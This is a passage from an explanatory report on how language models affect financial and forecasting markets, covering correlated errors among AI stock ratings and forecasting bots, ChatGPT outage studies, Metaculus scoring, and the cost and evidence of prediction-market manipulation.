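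Constant optimism almost automatically produces such a high correlation. Models that always give a Buy rating are all right when a stock rises and all wrong when it falls, even if they arrive at the rating in completely different ways. In calm markets, the unanimous Buys were right 61.9 per cent of the time, while stocks in the sample rose 53.2 per cent of the time. The difference could easily be luck, because there were only 97 unanimous Buys, over months that overlapped.

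The 0.96 also overstates how much the models agree, because Zhang leaves out every case in which at least one model recommended neither buying nor selling. DeepSeek recommended selling 205 times, or in 27.5 per cent of its calls, compared with 8.5 per cent for Gemini and 1.8 per cent for Claude. Few of DeepSeek's sell recommendations were among the 189 cases that Zhang compared, and in most of the rest at least one other model recommended neither buying nor selling.

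A shared bias towards optimism could spread to forums when people post the models' output. Hirshleifer and colleagues found that AI texts on both forums were more positive than human ones. In an extreme case where half of human articles and all AI articles are bullish, a 13.7 per cent share of AI articles would raise the bullish share of the total from 50 to 57 per cent. Readers could subtract this shared bias if they knew its size, as they could with equally inflated hotel ratings. Subtracting it wouldn't help with a model that recommends buying whatever the news is, because its recommendations contain no information.

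### Trading without ChatGPT

If many investors follow the same advice, their orders for a stock should become more one-sided, with most buying or most selling. Zhang cites a 2026 paper by Wang that found this pattern among companies with hard-to-read filings after ChatGPT's launch. UB School of Management's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift*, an article that AI wrote and university staff edited, describes research that also found more one-sided orders, for companies whose filings ChatGPT was good at explaining. But trading costs also fell, and there were fewer signs that some traders knew more than others.

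When investors' orders are mostly on one side, that is as ambiguous as when their comments agree, because investors who correctly understand good news will all want to buy. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) reports that small investors have traded more like large institutions around companies' earnings calls since ChatGPT's release. Some of this increased similarity may therefore come from small investors understanding the news better.

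ChatGPT's outages can isolate its effect on trading because they have technical causes unrelated to share prices. Comparing trading before and after its launch would also capture everything else that changed. In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, Xiaoxue He (2026) compared 21 outages during American trading hours in 2023 and 2024 with the same times of day on the previous five trading days.

Small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6 per cent during ChatGPT outages, so some of them were evidently using the chatbot to trade. Stocks' prices moved together less, and volatility fell by about 9 per cent. Price impact, the amount by which an order moves the price, fell by 15 per cent. Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT makes small investors think alike and turns their separate mistakes into swings that affect the whole market.

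An earlier outage study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025), also found lower price impact and calmer prices but draws the opposite conclusion. It attributes both effects to the absence of well-informed traders during outages. Either explanation could be right, since orders move prices more when other traders suspect that the buyer knows something.

Later price movements are a better guide, because prices should soon return to where they were if small investors are overreacting. When ChatGPT was working, prices tended to recover within three to five days of heavy selling by small investors, which suggests that they had sold too eagerly. During outages this pattern weakened or reversed. But small investors' purchases were followed by significantly worse three-day returns during outages than at other times, which may mean that ChatGPT normally helped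 them choose. The earlier study likewise found that AI-assisted trading made prices more informative in the long run.

Both results also rest on few events. Xiaoxue He has 1.56 million observations, but thousands of stocks share the same 21 outages. Outages show only what happens when people can't consult ChatGPT for a couple of hours. They don't measure the effect of AI-written posts, because those stay online during an outage.

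ChatGPT may have made prices more efficient at first and then less efficient as more people adopted it. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* models this possibility. Each new user trades on better information, but users' errors also become more correlated, so beyond some point more adoption makes prices less efficient. In the paper's data, price efficiency rose more after ChatGPT's launch for companies with more exposure to it, and these gains peaked about ten and a half months after the launch. That matches the model, but one peak after one launch could have many other causes.

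### When research stops paying

AI can also reduce the supply of honest information that investors depend on. *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) models news producers who earn money from visitors and can publish either truth or falsehood. Consumers search for information, and some are better than others at recognising the truth. In the model, AI processes and passes on information more efficiently, but it can take visitors away from producers and make falsehoods cheaper to produce. It also changes how well consumers can judge quality.

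Suppose an honest article about a company costs $100 to research and brings in $120, while an invented one costs $20 and brings in $30. If a quarter of readers get the gist from a chatbot and never visit, the honest article brings in $90 and loses $10, while the invented one brings in $22.50 and makes $2.50. If AI then cuts the cost of inventing an article to $1, the profit on the invented article rises to $21.50.

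Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet conclude that without adequate regulation, the amount of true information may fall while the share of misinformation rises. By regulation they mean holding publishers accountable, moderating content and protecting intellectual property. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Stiglitz linked the model to his 1980 paper with Sanford Grossman, which argued that nobody would have a reason to pay for research if share prices already reflected all information. An AI company that takes a publisher's work without paying also weakens the incentive to pay for research.

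The contrast between the two forums fits this model, since the signs of harm appeared where nobody checks posts or knows who wrote them. But on Seeking Alpha, people wrote about more companies because AI made writing easier, while in the model honest information could become scarcer. Both could happen, because AI-written articles about small companies still depend on facts that someone else has to publish.

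Some evidence suggests that companies have begun to publish fewer forecasts of their own results. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* found that after ChatGPT's launch, forecasts fell by 19.8 per cent among American companies followed by analysts with technical training, relative to other American companies. The proposed explanation is that chatbots sometimes invent forecasts, which makes a company's silence less noticeable and its real forecasts less believable. Investors absorbed the remaining forecasts faster, but share prices did not contain significantly more information overall. The study assumes that technically trained analysts use more AI, and its data end in 2023, so it covers only the first year of a change that has since gone much further.

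## Forecasting platforms when many forecasters use similar models

Forecasting sites are the best place to measure whether language models make forecasters' errors more alike, because their questions eventually resolve. The sites also receive many AI forecasts, both from declared bots and from people who ask a chatbot before giving their own probability.

### How Metaculus combines and scores forecasts

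A forecaster on Metaculus gives a probability for each question and can change or withdraw it until the question closes. The site's community prediction is the median of these forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. In a simple example from Metaculus that ignores the weights, Alex says 80 per cent, Bailey 60 and Cedar 20, so the median is 60. If Bailey withdraws, the median becomes 50, halfway between the remaining two forecasts.

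Giving recent forecasts more weight can substantially change the community prediction. Suppose five people forecast 30, 35, 40, 60 and 65 per cent, in order from oldest to newest, and their forecasts have weights of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The plain median is 40 per cent. The weighted median is 60 per cent, because that is the forecast at which the running total of weights passes 5.5, half the total weight. These weights are invented, but a burst of new forecasts can move a real community prediction in the same way, even if most people haven't changed their minds.

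When a question opens, Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while so that the earliest forecasts don't influence later ones too much.

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50 per cent gives 0.25. On questions that resolved in 2021, the community prediction scored 0.108.

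If the true chance of an event is q, the expected Brier score of a forecast p is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is avoidable error, and it is zero only if the forecaster says q. The second part is luck, which no forecaster can avoid. A scoring rule like this one, under which honesty gives the best expected score, is called proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* contrasts it with a rule that awards points equal to the probability the forecaster gave the correct outcome. Under that rule, someone who believes an outcome is 70 per cent likely expects 0.58 points for saying so but 0.70 for claiming to be certain of it.

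### How Metaculus separates bots from people

Metaculus leaves bots out of the community prediction by default, and labels any combined forecast that counts them "Include Bots". Bots compete in a series of tournaments called FutureEval, where they submit forecasts through an API. In spring 2026, each question was open to bots for only 90 minutes. Metaculus also hid the forecasts of professionals who answered some of the same questions, so that the bots couldn't copy them. A few bots compete openly against people in another tournament, the Metaculus Cup.

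These rules distinguish between kinds of accounts, but an account doesn't show where its forecasts came from. If someone pastes a chatbot's probability into an ordinary account, it still counts as a human forecast in the community prediction.

### How good AI forecasters are

In the spring tournament, ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered 99 questions in common. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, reports that the professionals led by 1.25 points a question, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. The score for a question is

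100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. The table converts each tournament's average into an easier comparison: what the bot team would have said about an event that happened and that the professionals had given an 80 per cent chance.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Equivalent bot forecast | Professionals significantly ahead? |
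|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 71% | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 73% | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 67% | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 65% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 80% | No |

The summer result comes from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December 2026. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, but in summer only four did.

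AI has probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In August, AI programs held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with Preseen, which makes one of these programs, but the leaderboard is public. By November, the blogger Scott Alexander was writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters equalled or beat top humans on traditional questions.

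Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, from a company that sells forecasts by human superforecasters, disagrees. It says that language models haven't matched the superforecasters in the company's work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small. It also points to professional forecasters' large leads over AI on Metaculus, but those leads almost disappeared in the 2026 tournaments. Its better objection is that Metaculus's tournament questions are all short-term. Nobody yet knows whether AI does as well on questions that take ten years to resolve.

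### Why adding more bots made the team worse

In spring, teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, and larger teams did worse. In summer, a team of the best ten bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. The added bots were weaker, but even weak bots should have helped if their errors had been independent.

Suppose ten good bots each have an error variance of 1, and 264 weak ones each have an error variance of 4. If their errors are independent, adding the weak bots to the average lowers its expected squared error from 0.10 to 0.014, because most of the errors cancel. If every pair of bots has an error correlation of 0.7, far less of the error cancels, and adding the weak bots raises the expected squared error from 0.73 to 2.7.

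Metaculus took the median of the bots' forecasts on yes-or-no questions, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism. A shared bias among the weaker bots, or too much caution, would produce the same pattern, but in each case the problem is that many bots were wrong in the same direction.

When Metaculus surveyed bot makers after the spring tournament, the ten highest-placed respondents outside Metaculus all used a recent version of OpenAI's GPT-5 for their final forecasts, and nine of them used the same version, GPT-5.4. Some makers try to avoid relying on the same model as everyone else. The best open-source bot, nostreambot, takes the median of several companies' models and includes xAI's Grok because its errors are less correlated with the others'.

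### What a correlation of 0.77 means

Spiro made the most direct measurement of shared error between models from different companies. He gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the titles and background descriptions of 568 Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025, and asked each model for a probability. He then calculated the signed error on each question (the forecast probability minus the outcome) and correlated the errors for each pair of models. The correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude and about 0.75 between Gemini and each of the other two, for an average of 0.77. All three models also leaned towards Yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points.

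Some models may have seen the answers in training. Spiro flagged 154 questions that all three models got right with near certainty. Without those questions, the average correlation was much the same, at 0.78.

This measure counts bad luck as error. Two perfect forecasters would both say 50 per cent before each of a hundred tosses of a fair coin. Both would have an error of −0.5 when the coin landed heads and +0.5 when it landed tails. Their errors would have a correlation of exactly 1, although neither had made a mistake or copied the other.

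The two parts of the Brier score show how large this effect can be. Let u be the average of q(1 − q), the part due to luck, and let s² be the variance of each forecaster's own mistakes. If those mistakes are unbiased and completely independent, the correlation between two forecasters' errors is still

u/(u + s²)

The community prediction scored 0.084 on Spiro's questions, so u was at most 0.084 given what the community knew. The three models scored 0.175 on average. Luck alone could therefore produce a correlation of about 0.5 between the models.

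A good part of the 0.77 is still unexplained, and similar training is only one possible cause. Spiro's models couldn't search for news, while the people on Metaculus could. Two models that miss the same announcement will make similar errors even if they have nothing else in common. Modern tournament bots read the news before forecasting, so their errors may be less alike.

Spiro's figure of 0.1 to 0.3 for people comes from earlier research on other questions and is probably far too low a baseline. Two people who each scored 0.12 on the same questions could show a correlation of up to 0.7 (0.084/0.12) even if their mistakes were independent. The comparison needs pairs of individual Metaculus forecasters, scored on the same questions at the same time and with access to the same news.

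A larger study has the same gap. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six Claude and Qwen models on 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, again without search. The correlation between the models' squared errors averaged 0.42 for events before their training data ended and 0.62 for later events. Li and colleagues suggest that the Claude models converge on the same cautious forecasts when the answer isn't in their training data. That may be right, but a surprising result raises the squared error of every cautious forecaster. If two people forecast 30 per cent for every question, both have a squared error of 0.09 when the event doesn't happen and 0.49 when it does, which is again a perfect correlation.

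The four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. A forecaster who always forecast the overall share of Yes outcomes would have scored 0.216. The models' scores are poor compared with those in the 2026 tournaments, and the most likely reason is the lack of news.

### Did the errors reach the human crowd?

Shared errors among models matter to the community prediction only if people adopt them. Spiro looked for this in 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. He compared the last community prediction before that November with the first one after 1 February 2023, and fitted the equation

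change in community prediction = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − old prediction) + β₂ × (models' forecast − old prediction)

The β₁ term allows for people moving towards the truth as they learn more. Without this term, the community seemed to move towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. When the term was included, the estimate of β₂ was 0.023, meaning that the community rose by about a quarter of a point when the models were 10 points above it. The 95 per cent interval for that change ran from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 0.7, so the study detected no transfer.

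The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a true effect as large as its estimate. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would take about 1,300 questions, roughly seven times as many as the study used, because the standard error would have to fall from 0.025 to about 0.009. Spiro's suggestion of about 500 questions therefore looks too low.

A bigger problem is that the forecasts Spiro used to represent AI advice came from models that nobody could have consulted by February 2023, when ChatGPT had been available for two months. The best model also scored 0.161 on these questions against the community's 0.084 (lower is better), so a sensible forecaster would have ignored its advice anyway. In 2026, the best AI forecasters are about as good as professionals, and copying them is an easy way to get a good score. Spiro's result is therefore weak evidence even about early 2023, and almost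 none about the present.

Spiro also found that, across five subject areas, people's biases had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' biases before ChatGPT's launch and −0.28 afterwards. He infers that the models learned existing human biases from their training data. That is plausible, but luck could produce the same pattern. If technology questions happened to resolve No unusually often in those years, both people and models would appear to have overestimated the probability of Yes. The apparent reversal could easily be noise too, because there were only five subject areas, one of which had just six questions after the launch.

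### Copies of one model

Begin and colleagues avoided the problem of luck by using questions with known answers. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, chose between a true and a false answer to each of 50 questions and bet on their choice in a simulated prediction market. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for one copy alone. The difference is within the margin of error, so the other nine copies brought no detectable improvement.

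Some correlation would appear even among people who had no contact, because everyone is more likely to get hard questions wrong. If people are right 95 per cent of the time on one half of a quiz and 45 per cent on the other half, their errors will have a correlation of 0.3. The correlation between the copies' errors was well above that. The researchers also tested the effect of temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random as it increases. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 and hardly affected accuracy.

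Much of the similarity came from preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and adjust it to favour the better one. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same model from just before and after this step.

| Model | Error correlation before | Error correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
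| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton's version of Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

Only the preference training differed, so it probably caused the increase. The Princeton figures exaggerate the increase, because that model was barely better than guessing before the training, and random guesses have uncorrelated errors. Preference training also made the larger Tulu model much more accurate, so a single answer from it is more useful, but consulting nine more copies adds less than it would have before the training.

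Mixing models made errors less correlated. The correlation was 0.40 across four small models from different developers, compared with 0.68 between copies of the same model. For a group of ten, that raises the effective number of independent forecasts from 1.4 to 2.2. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, worked nearly as well and didn't reduce accuracy. A system can also learn how much weight to give each model instead of weighting them equally.

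These numbers may not carry over to current forecasting bots. The models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters and were far weaker than today's best. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and none were about the future. On such questions, a popular false belief pulls every model towards the same wrong answer. Begin and colleagues accept that this may have inflated the correlations.

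A survey of more than 350 language models by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) makes it less likely that the result is a quirk of a few small models. It found that correlated errors were widespread and increased with capability, according to Begin and colleagues. The survey can't establish why they increased. Better models get the easy questions right, so their remaining mistakes are concentrated on the same hard ones, which could raise the correlation by itself. This effect can't explain much of the change in the smaller Tulu model, whose accuracy rose by only 2.3 points while its error correlation rose by 0.24. The experiment is better evidence of one cause than the survey is.

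### When AI forecasts improve the crowd

Forecasters can still benefit from using AI. In a 2024 experiment with 991 people, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues found that a chatbot assistant improved forecasting accuracy by 24 to 28 per cent. The assistant ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which forecasts much less accurately than today's systems.

What matters for the crowd is how far people move towards the AI. Suppose a large crowd's average forecast has an avoidable squared error of A, and the AI's forecast has one of B, with the two errors independent. If everyone moves a fraction w of the way from their own opinion to the AI's forecast, the crowd's avoidable error becomes

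(1 − w)²A + w²B

The table takes A as 0.02.

| How far people move towards the AI | AI has twice the crowd's error | AI has the same error | AI has half the crowd's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 25% | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.012 |
| 50% | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| 75% | 0.024 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| All the way | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

Moderate use of the AI helps in every column, even when the AI is the worse forecaster. Copying the AI outright is never the best choice, even when it is twice as good as the crowd, because copying discards the crowd's own information.

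Forecasters seeking the best personal score will tend to rely on the AI more than is best for the community prediction. Suppose the AI and the crowd's average each have an error of 0.02, while each person alone has an error of 0.06. To get the best personal score, each person should move 0.06/(0.06 + 0.02), or 75 per cent, of the way to the AI. Moving 50 per cent would be better for the community prediction, because averaging has already removed much of the individuals' error. Even if everyone is diligent and honest, the crowd therefore loses some of the possible gain, though it still does better than it would without AI (0.013 instead of 0.020).

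People's errors overlap with the AI's to some extent to begin with, because both draw on the same news, so the actual gains are smaller than those in the table.

### Counting the same forecast twice

Copied forecasts do more harm when readers take them for independent confirmation. Suppose a reader gives an event a 50 per cent chance, then sees an AI forecast that is four times as likely to be made if the event will happen as if it won't. The reader should move to odds of 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. If a columnist repeats the forecast without naming the source, and the reader counts it as new evidence, the odds become 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. Counting it a third time takes the reader to 98 per cent, although the single forecast behind all three justifies only 80.

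Agreement between two AI forecasters can mislead. Such systems usually run on a leading model such as ChatGPT or Claude, with extra software to guide the research, so two of them may well agree even when they are wrong. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040, and it said 7 per cent. He checked this against Preseen's system, which said 8.8 per cent, and commented "not bad!" He also asked a human superforecaster, who said 5 to 10 per cent. Her forecast was the more useful check, provided that she hadn't asked an AI herself.

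AI forecasters can also copy people, because they read prediction markets and people's forecasts. Good Judgment argues that an AI anchored to market prices has to change its forecast when the market moves, even if the market is overreacting. It describes a question about the US central bank on which its superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and turned out to be right.

People and an AI can create false agreement by adjusting to each other's forecasts. Suppose people's own evidence points to 32 per cent and the AI's points to 20. If each moves halfway from its own figure towards the other's published forecast, they settle at 28 and 24 per cent. A reader sees two sources only 4 points apart and concludes that the answer is about 26. That is a reasonable estimate, since it is also the midpoint of 20 and 32, but the small gap makes the reader too confident in it, because the evidence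 behind the two forecasts was 12 points apart.

Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows side-by-side forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies, along with the AI systems' reasoning. This makes disagreements easy to find, and the reasoning may show whether an AI relied on someone else's forecast. Bright Line Watch warns that the forecasts have different dates. A later forecast could have drawn on an earlier one, so close agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts.

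Metaculus already has a partial remedy, a blind period at the start of each question when the community prediction is hidden and neither people nor bots can copy it. Forecasters can still all ask the same chatbot during that period, and the site can't detect it. Metaculus could ask forecasters for their own probability first and a revised one after consulting an AI, then publish a separate median for each. Estimize's blind forecasts worked in much the same way. The separate medians would at least show readers how much of the agreement existed before anyone asked the AI.

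## Pushing the price in a prediction market

Anyone with an account on a review site can influence a rating by posting a few words. In a prediction market, only trades move the price, and a trader who turns out to be wrong loses money. A thousand fake comments don't change the price unless they persuade someone to trade. That should make markets much harder to corrupt with AI-generated text, though there are ways to avoid the cost of trading.

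### What a push costs

*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes an automated market in which the cost of moving the price can be calculated exactly. Anyone can replace the current probability with their own. They receive a score for the new probability but must pay the score of the one they replaced. The score is b·ln(r), where r is the probability given to the outcome that happened and b sets how much money it takes to move the price.

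Someone who raises the price from p to q therefore gains b·ln(q/p) if the event happens. If it doesn't, they lose

b·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Traders put up this possible loss in advance, so it is the cost of moving the price. The table is based on a b of $100 and the assumption that 50 per cent was the right price.

| Push from 50% to | Money put up | Gain if the event happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
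| 55% | $10.50 | $9.50 | $0.50 |
| 70% | $51.10 | $33.60 | $8.70 |
| 90% | $160.90 | $58.80 | $51.10 |

Using many accounts doesn't make the push cheaper, although such a Sybil attack is very effective against an average or a median. If 20 accounts each raise the price by one point, taking it from 50 to 70 per cent, together they pay the same $51.10 as a single account would.

A trader who knows that the correct probability is 50 per cent can move the price back from 70 and expect to gain the $8.70 that the manipulator expects to lose. To hold the price at 70, the manipulator has to pay again after every correction. Traders have much less reason to correct small errors, because they can expect to gain only 50 cents from reversing a 5-point push.

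### How a manipulator could improve the price

Hanson and Oprea argue in *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004) that manipulators can make prices more accurate, because their losses pay other people to find out the truth.

Suppose the price is 50 per cent, and research costing $5 would show whether the true chance is 40 or 60 per cent, which are equally likely. A trader who did the research and corrected the price would expect to earn only $2 from the trade, so nobody does it. If a manipulator pushes the price to 70 per cent, correcting it would earn about $19 if the true chance is 40 per cent and $2 if it is 60, or nearly $11 on average. That is more than the research costs, so a trader does it and moves the price to the true chance.

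In his blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson argues that a single manipulative purchase raises the price if nobody responds to it, but that the general possibility of manipulation makes prices more accurate on average. This is because it attracts traders who expect to win money from manipulators. He adds that this isn't an "absolute guarantee".

The argument needs several assumptions. In Hanson and Oprea's model, traders don't mind risk, can learn more by making an effort, and are unsure what price the manipulator wants. If they know which way manipulators lean on average, they allow for it, and the lean doesn't affect the price. In the example, somebody also has to suspect that the jump to 70 per cent had no information behind it. Traders who think an insider caused it will leave the price alone or buy more.

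### Laboratory tests

Early experiments supported Hanson and Oprea. In one from 2006, some traders earned a bonus if prices were high. The other traders knew this and allowed for it, so the manipulation failed. In another, manipulators earned bonuses for misleading people who were watching the market to forecast the outcome, but the forecasts were no less accurate.

In both experiments, the manipulators lost their own money on bad trades. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) removed this restraint. Eight traders each received a clue about which of two events would occur, and each clue was right two thirds of the time. In 16 of the 20 rounds, they traded alongside a manipulator who knew the answer and had a third of all the money. The manipulator's pay depended only on how much the forecasters watching the market invested in the wrong event, so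 trading losses didn't reduce it.

In two sets of rounds without manipulators, prices had correlations of 0.69 and 0.59 with the best estimate from all eight clues combined. With manipulators, the correlation was 0.02. Average prices stayed between 46 and 72 whatever the truth was, so the market was nearly useless, though it didn't point strongly to a wrong answer.

Deck and colleagues deliberately designed the experiment to favour the manipulator, and they used only one group of eight traders for each version, so some of the difference could come from who took part. Still, the experiment identifies the dangerous case, which is a well-funded manipulator in a small market who values the false price more than the money lost. A government or a political donor could fit that description. Rothschild and Sethi (2015) found a "modestly successful" attempt by a well-funded trader in the 2012 US presidential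 market on Intrade, an earlier betting site, but the market's forecasts remained very accurate.

### Small pushes in 817 markets

*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes the largest field test, which was run on Manifold, a site where users create and trade in thousands of markets. In each of 817 markets, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly chose whether to raise the price by 5 percentage points, lower it by 5 or leave it alone. Their trades therefore opened a 10-point gap between the average price in the markets they pushed up and the average in those they pushed down.

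Other traders did not fully correct the pushes, and more than half of the effect remained after two months. The gap was about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points on the last figure.

Some markets resisted better than others.

| Share of the push undone after a week | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Same question also on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
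| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| At least the median number of comments | 31% | 16% |

Only the difference for recent trading is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but all four differences fit Rasooly and Rozzi's explanation, which is that traders without another source treat the market price as evidence and so partly believe a false price. Traders who have a Metaculus forecast can check the price against it.

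Little money was at stake. Manifold's users traded in a play currency, which they could buy at 100 units to the dollar and give to charity at the same rate, but couldn't turn back into cash. Rasooly and Rozzi also left out any market that would have cost more than 200 units, or $2, to move by 5 points. When the price is near 50 per cent, someone who corrects such a push can expect to earn about 5 per cent of their stake, so the reward was at most about 10 cents for charity. This probably helps explain why many of the errors survived.

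A follow-up experiment used a currency that users could exchange for nearly its full value in dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi pushed prices up or down by 4 points in 110 markets, spending $15.72 on average. Prices seemed to recover faster than in the first experiment, though not completely within the six days with full data. But these markets were also more active, and there were too few of them to show whether real money caused the faster recovery.

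Neither experiment provides much evidence about markets with millions of dollars at stake, where traders can earn a lot by correcting a large error. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that pushes to the price might still last longer in those markets, because they would cost more to undo and would look more like trades by someone with inside knowledge.

### Persuading other people to trade

A manipulator can use false text to get other traders to pay for much of the push. Suppose again that 50 per cent is the right price and b is $100. The manipulator spends $10.50 to raise the price to 55 per cent, then publishes a fake poll. Readers who believe it spend another $40.50, raising the price to 70 per cent. The manipulator then sells everything for $13.60, a profit of about $3, and the sale lowers the price only to 66 per cent. Without the poll, the same purchase would have had an expected loss of 50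 cents.

This is a pump-and-dump, and as in the stock market, it works only if somebody believes the text. Traders have a reason to check it because they have money at stake, but a fake report from a war zone may be impossible to check for hours, and by then the manipulator has sold. Small markets also get few comments. The markets in Rasooly and Rozzi's main experiment had 3.5 on average, so a handful of machine-written comments could easily outnumber the real ones.

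People used words to move market prices before language models could help. Giberson, in *More on Prediction Market Manipulation*, describes a candidate for the US Congress, James Miceli, whose website asked visitors to show their support by buying his shares on a play-money market. The appeal was open and involved no fake supporters. Rasooly and Rozzi call the use of comments to shift prices "manipulation through buzz" and leave it as an open question. They could test it much as they tested trades, by posting comments in randomly chosen markets and tracking the prices.

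The simulated market of Begin and colleagues, which used Hanson's rule, gives a hint of what such a test might find. They also had the ten copies of their model debate in text instead of betting. When nine were honest and one was trying to mislead, debate gave the right answer 74.0 per cent of the time and the market 67.6 per cent. When nine were trying to mislead, debate fell to 44.0 per cent but the market only to 59.6 per cent. Misleading arguments did more damage than misleading bets when most of the copies were trying to mislead, and AI-generated text makes such a majority easier to create. However, the simulation tested arguments and bets separately, while a real manipulator would use both.

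### Prices quoted as news

A manipulator may not care what other traders think if journalists report the price. Polymarket has a partnership with Dow Jones that includes the *Wall Street Journal*, and rival markets have similar deals with CNN, CNBC and Fox. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 173.7 million trades with 6,990 news articles from 2024 and 2025. It found 44,976 times when concentrated buying or selling moved a price by at least 5 points.

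In the days after such a move, articles on the subject quoted the market's odds about 33 per cent more often than in that market's ordinary weeks. A real event could have caused both the trading and the articles, so this doesn't show that journalists were reacting to the price. The study doesn't identify any of the moves as manipulation, and it doesn't involve AI-written text.

A manipulator seeking news coverage would save little, if anything, by targeting obscure markets. The typical 5-point move took $5,171 of trading in the least prominent fifth of markets and $56,927 in the most prominent fifth. But news articles quoted the odds within a week of 0.55 per cent of moves in the obscure markets, compared with 6.93 per cent in the prominent ones. Dividing the cost of a move by the chance of a quotation gives roughly $0.7 million to $1.0 million per quotation at every level of prominence,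 and $455,000 for political markets as a whole.

These figures count the money a manipulator would have to trade, not the money lost. As Ibrahim and Zaki point out, the buyer still owns the contracts and can sell them. Under Hanson's rule, a manipulator who pushes the price from 50 to 55 per cent loses, on average, about 5 per cent of the money put up. If the same were true on Polymarket, $1 million of trading would cost about $50,000, but this is only a rough guide because Polymarket matches buyers with sellers instead of using Hanson's rule. The figures could also be too low. If real events prompted most of the articles, a push without such an event would attract fewer quotations, and each one would cost more.

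Once a newspaper has quoted the false price, traders may take the article for independent confirmation, although the number came from their own market.

### Fake trading volume

Wash trading means buying and selling without taking a real position, to make a market look busier than it is. One person might sell contracts from one of their accounts to another and then buy them back. A study by four researchers at Columbia University and Barnard College put such trades at about 25 per cent of Polymarket's volume over three years, according to Gizmodo's *Study Finds Around a Quarter of Polymarket Trades Are Fake*. The researchers stress that their results are estimates (Fortune, 2025). The study's January 2026 version, *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* by Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, explains that wash trading is hard to detect because some of it resembles lawful automated trading.

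*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) reports a far lower figure. Across 600 Polymarket markets, the median share of wash trades was 0.97 per cent and the highest was 22.2 per cent. The paper counted only trades in which an account traded with itself, or in which two accounts traded and soon afterwards swapped roles. If account A sells to B, B to C and C back to A, this method misses all three trades, while a method that follows the whole network of accounts can catch them. The two figures also measure different things. A few very large markets full of wash trades could raise the share of total volume without changing the median market.

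Wash trades involve no text, human or AI-generated, and needn't move the price, but they are dangerous because they make it look more trustworthy. Yash Kanoria, one of the Columbia researchers, told Fortune that wash trading adds neither liquidity nor information. Yet readers could reasonably take high volume as a sign that many people have tested the price, since busy markets resisted Rasooly and Rozzi's pushes better. Journalists may do the same. In Ibrahim and Zaki's data, a market's earlier trading volume was a much better predictor of whether articles would quote it than the size of the price move. If fake volume affects journalists the same way as real volume, it could be a cheap way to get a small market into the news.

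### Changing the result

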